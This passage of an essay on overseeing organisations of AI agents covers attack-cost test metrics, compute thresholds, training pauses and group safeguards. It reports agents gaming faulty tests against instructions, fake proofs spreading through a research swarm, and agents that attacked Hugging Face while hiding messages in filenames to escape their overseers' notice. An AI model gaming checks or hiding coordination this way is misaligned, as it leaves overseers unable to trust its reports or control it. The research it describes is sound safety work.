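| 2 | 39% | $200 |
| 3 | 76% | $300 |
| 5 | 98% | $500 |

The money alone doesn't explain the difference. Five agents that each attempted the whole attack separately would also cost up to $500, but the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be only 13%. The company therefore has to test different ways of organising the agents as well as larger budgets. (Real defenders might notice the failed tries, which would make the team less effective than this.)

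Testers usually fix the spending and report the score. That is fine if spending more would hardly change the score, but here it would change it enormously. Testers could instead fix the score and report how much it costs to reach. In the example, a 50% chance of success costs about $300, from which the company can judge who could afford the attack. If running costs fall fourfold a year, the same attack will cost about $75 after one year and less than $20 after two.

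Another measure is the largest budget at which agents do at least as well as people with the same money. Agents often do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Better organisation can move the budget at which people overtake them, without any change to the model.

No company can test every arrangement of agents, and some of the best ones may not exist yet. Cursor's reorganised swarm got much better results from the same models, so a test that used the old swarm would have underestimated what those models could do. It makes sense to repeat a safety test when somebody finds a better way to organise agents, even if the models' weights haven't changed.

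### Thresholds based on training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

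The threshold doesn't include the compute for running the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, and running a model takes two. A developer could therefore train a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens using 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. A million copies, each generating 40 tokens a second, would use another 10^25 operations in about two weeks, but the model would still be under the limit.

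Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift from training to inference undermines thresholds of this kind. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^25 if its users used ten times as much computation on each task. This rule is for a model that works longer on each task. Nobody has a comparable rule for organisations of models, and it would presumably depend on how well the task can be divided.

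A training threshold can still be useful for finding the companies that matter most, because the strongest models still take a great deal of training. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, uses one this way. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. It would limit the share of their compute they could use for that research, and running AI agents would count towards the limit along with training and experiments. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

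Enforcing such a limit requires knowing what a company's chips are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and let an independent auditor check the totals. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

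Larsen and Dean's cap doesn't restrict the compute a company uses to serve customers, unless the company trains on the results. A customer could therefore rent a very large number of instances and organise them to trade shares, design weapons or do mathematics. A cap on AI research can slow runaway self-improvement, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligent organisation out of models that already exist.

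### What a pause in training delays

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in November 2026. At the end of that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other projects, including alignment. Its existing models stayed available.

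During a delay like this, chips that would have trained the new model can run more copies of existing ones, and people can keep improving the software that coordinates those copies.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate assumes that the company's other research continues.

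By a rough calculation, a company can make up much of the lost time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of research makes training about 13% more efficient. Compute also grows by about 180% a year in the project's model (ronbodkin, 2026, *AI Takeoff*), which adds another 13% in six weeks. With both gains, a three-month training run reaches the same level in about ten weeks, so the company recovers nearly three of the six weeks it lost. The modelled delay is smaller still, presumably because researchers can also improve existing models with further training.

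Keeping a new model out of AI research for a while appears to have a larger effect. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it for every new model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

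These gains are also limited by what older models can do. Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result from the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The exact numbers of days are unreliable. The AI Futures model assumes that AI's research taste improves quickly. Ronbodkin slowed the improvement of one part of this, the ability to judge whether a good test result will carry over to real use, to a sixth of the original rate. This moved the model's date for the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a much larger shift than any of the delays above. The comparison between the policies is more credible, because a waiting period affects the AI workforce with every new model, while a single training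 delay affects it once.

If single models had already stopped improving, a pause in training would delay very little. If a flat budget pays for four times as many copies each year, a company could still run about 17% more copies at the end of a six-week pause than at the start.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree to limit individual models by not training them beyond a certain *perplexity*, another way of expressing a model's loss, until people understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki acknowledges that this wouldn't cover advances made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Those models could then probably build smarter AI despite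 the limit.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would slow progress and could be a basis for stricter rules. But they worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in larger models, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Companies would also find better ways of organising agents during such a pause, but they could use those immediately.

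### When one agent cheats

Experiments with teams suggest that a company can't make running more copies safe just by ensuring that every copy behaves well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

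When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' work that included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which the agents seem to have taken as permission to cheat. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who didn't read it cheated in only 4 of 68, so being in a team did not by itself cause the cheating.

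An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed work still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learn from a cheat how to get past a test that all honest solutions fail.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends on the task.

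Models also differ in how they respond to teammates' cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model may resist one kind of pressure from its teammates but not another.

In a large organisation of agents, at least one is likely to cheat eventually. If 100 agents each had a 7% chance of cheating on a task, independently of the others, the chance that none of them would cheat would be less than one in a thousand. The organisation's behaviour then depends on what happens to that first cheat. Vaid found that after a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. He recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden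 tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

A cheat can spread quickly among agents even when nobody plants it. This happened in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents staged a boycott over a flaw in a proof checker. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures, a shared library, a message board and a way to write to each other. Cheating began when the agents reached the harder conjectures. According to tbreak, fake solutions to all the remaining problems then spread through the library in 27 minutes.

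The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter checked the fake proofs, boycotted the work or filed complaints. The honest agents outnumbered the cheats but couldn't protect the results, because all the agents used the same library and nobody was reading the complaints. As a case study of one swarm, this is weaker evidence than Vaid's experiments on whether working in a group makes agents cheat, but it is good evidence that honest members can't protect an organisation if they can't remove bad work.

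### Safeguards for groups

Some researchers think safeguards should apply to groups of agents from the start. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level general ability might first appear in a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but individually lack that ability. If so, a company that tested each agent separately could miss its arrival.

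*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes that agents should deal with each other in *sandbox economies*, artificial markets with rules, audits and records of each agent's reputation. These markets can be more or less *permeable*, or open to the human economy. In a fully permeable market, agents trade alongside people. An impermeable market could serve as a testing ground for agents that will do risky work, because nothing they do there affects the outside world.

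This approach suits a patchwork of agents with different owners, since they have to trade to cooperate. It is less suited to a company with a million copies of its own model. Those copies share files and follow one plan, so they may have no market to regulate. Vaid's and Paglieri's agents also shared records, which helped the cheating spread.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that groups of agents can be safer than single models. They propose that developers build a system from agents with deliberately narrow abilities and permissions, and control how the agents interact. For example, an agent that could read both private data and untrusted web pages would not be able to send messages to the outside world, because an attacker could otherwise use a web page to make it leak the data. If something went wrong, people could trace the problem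 to one part of the system and fix that part.

Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system would get less general ability from the same compute. They also insist on limits for the coordinating agent, because otherwise one very powerful model would be in charge again. This condition may be the hardest to meet. Cursor could use cheap models as workers, but it relied on frontier models to plan, and a company competing on difficult projects would have good reason to do the same.

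### Records and chips

Organisations of agents should be easier to oversee than a single very capable model, because they need a lot of chips and leave written records of their coordination.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, points out that if the first superhuman AI were extremely expensive to run, the world might not have enough compute for it to stage a rebellion. Researchers could also study it for years before it became cheap. If it cost $10,000 an hour at first and running costs fell fourfold a year, it would cost about $40 an hour after four years. Those years would be a useful warning period only if people spent them studying the systems that will later be cheap. They would have to pay to run large teams of agents in safety tests, because testing one agent would miss abilities that only a team has.

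Larsen and Dean's proposed logs would include transcripts of agents' work, so an auditor could see what agents told each other as well as how much compute they used. Agents may even point out the problem themselves, as they did in Paglieri's swarm, where a person reading the complaint box could have stopped the cheating.

But agents don't always use the channels people give them. OpenAI's researchers disclosed in August 2026 that a group of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how one agent used filenames inside a compromised software system as a hidden message board for the others. Another agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. The agents left a record in both cases, but an auditor who read only their official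 messages would have missed the filenames.
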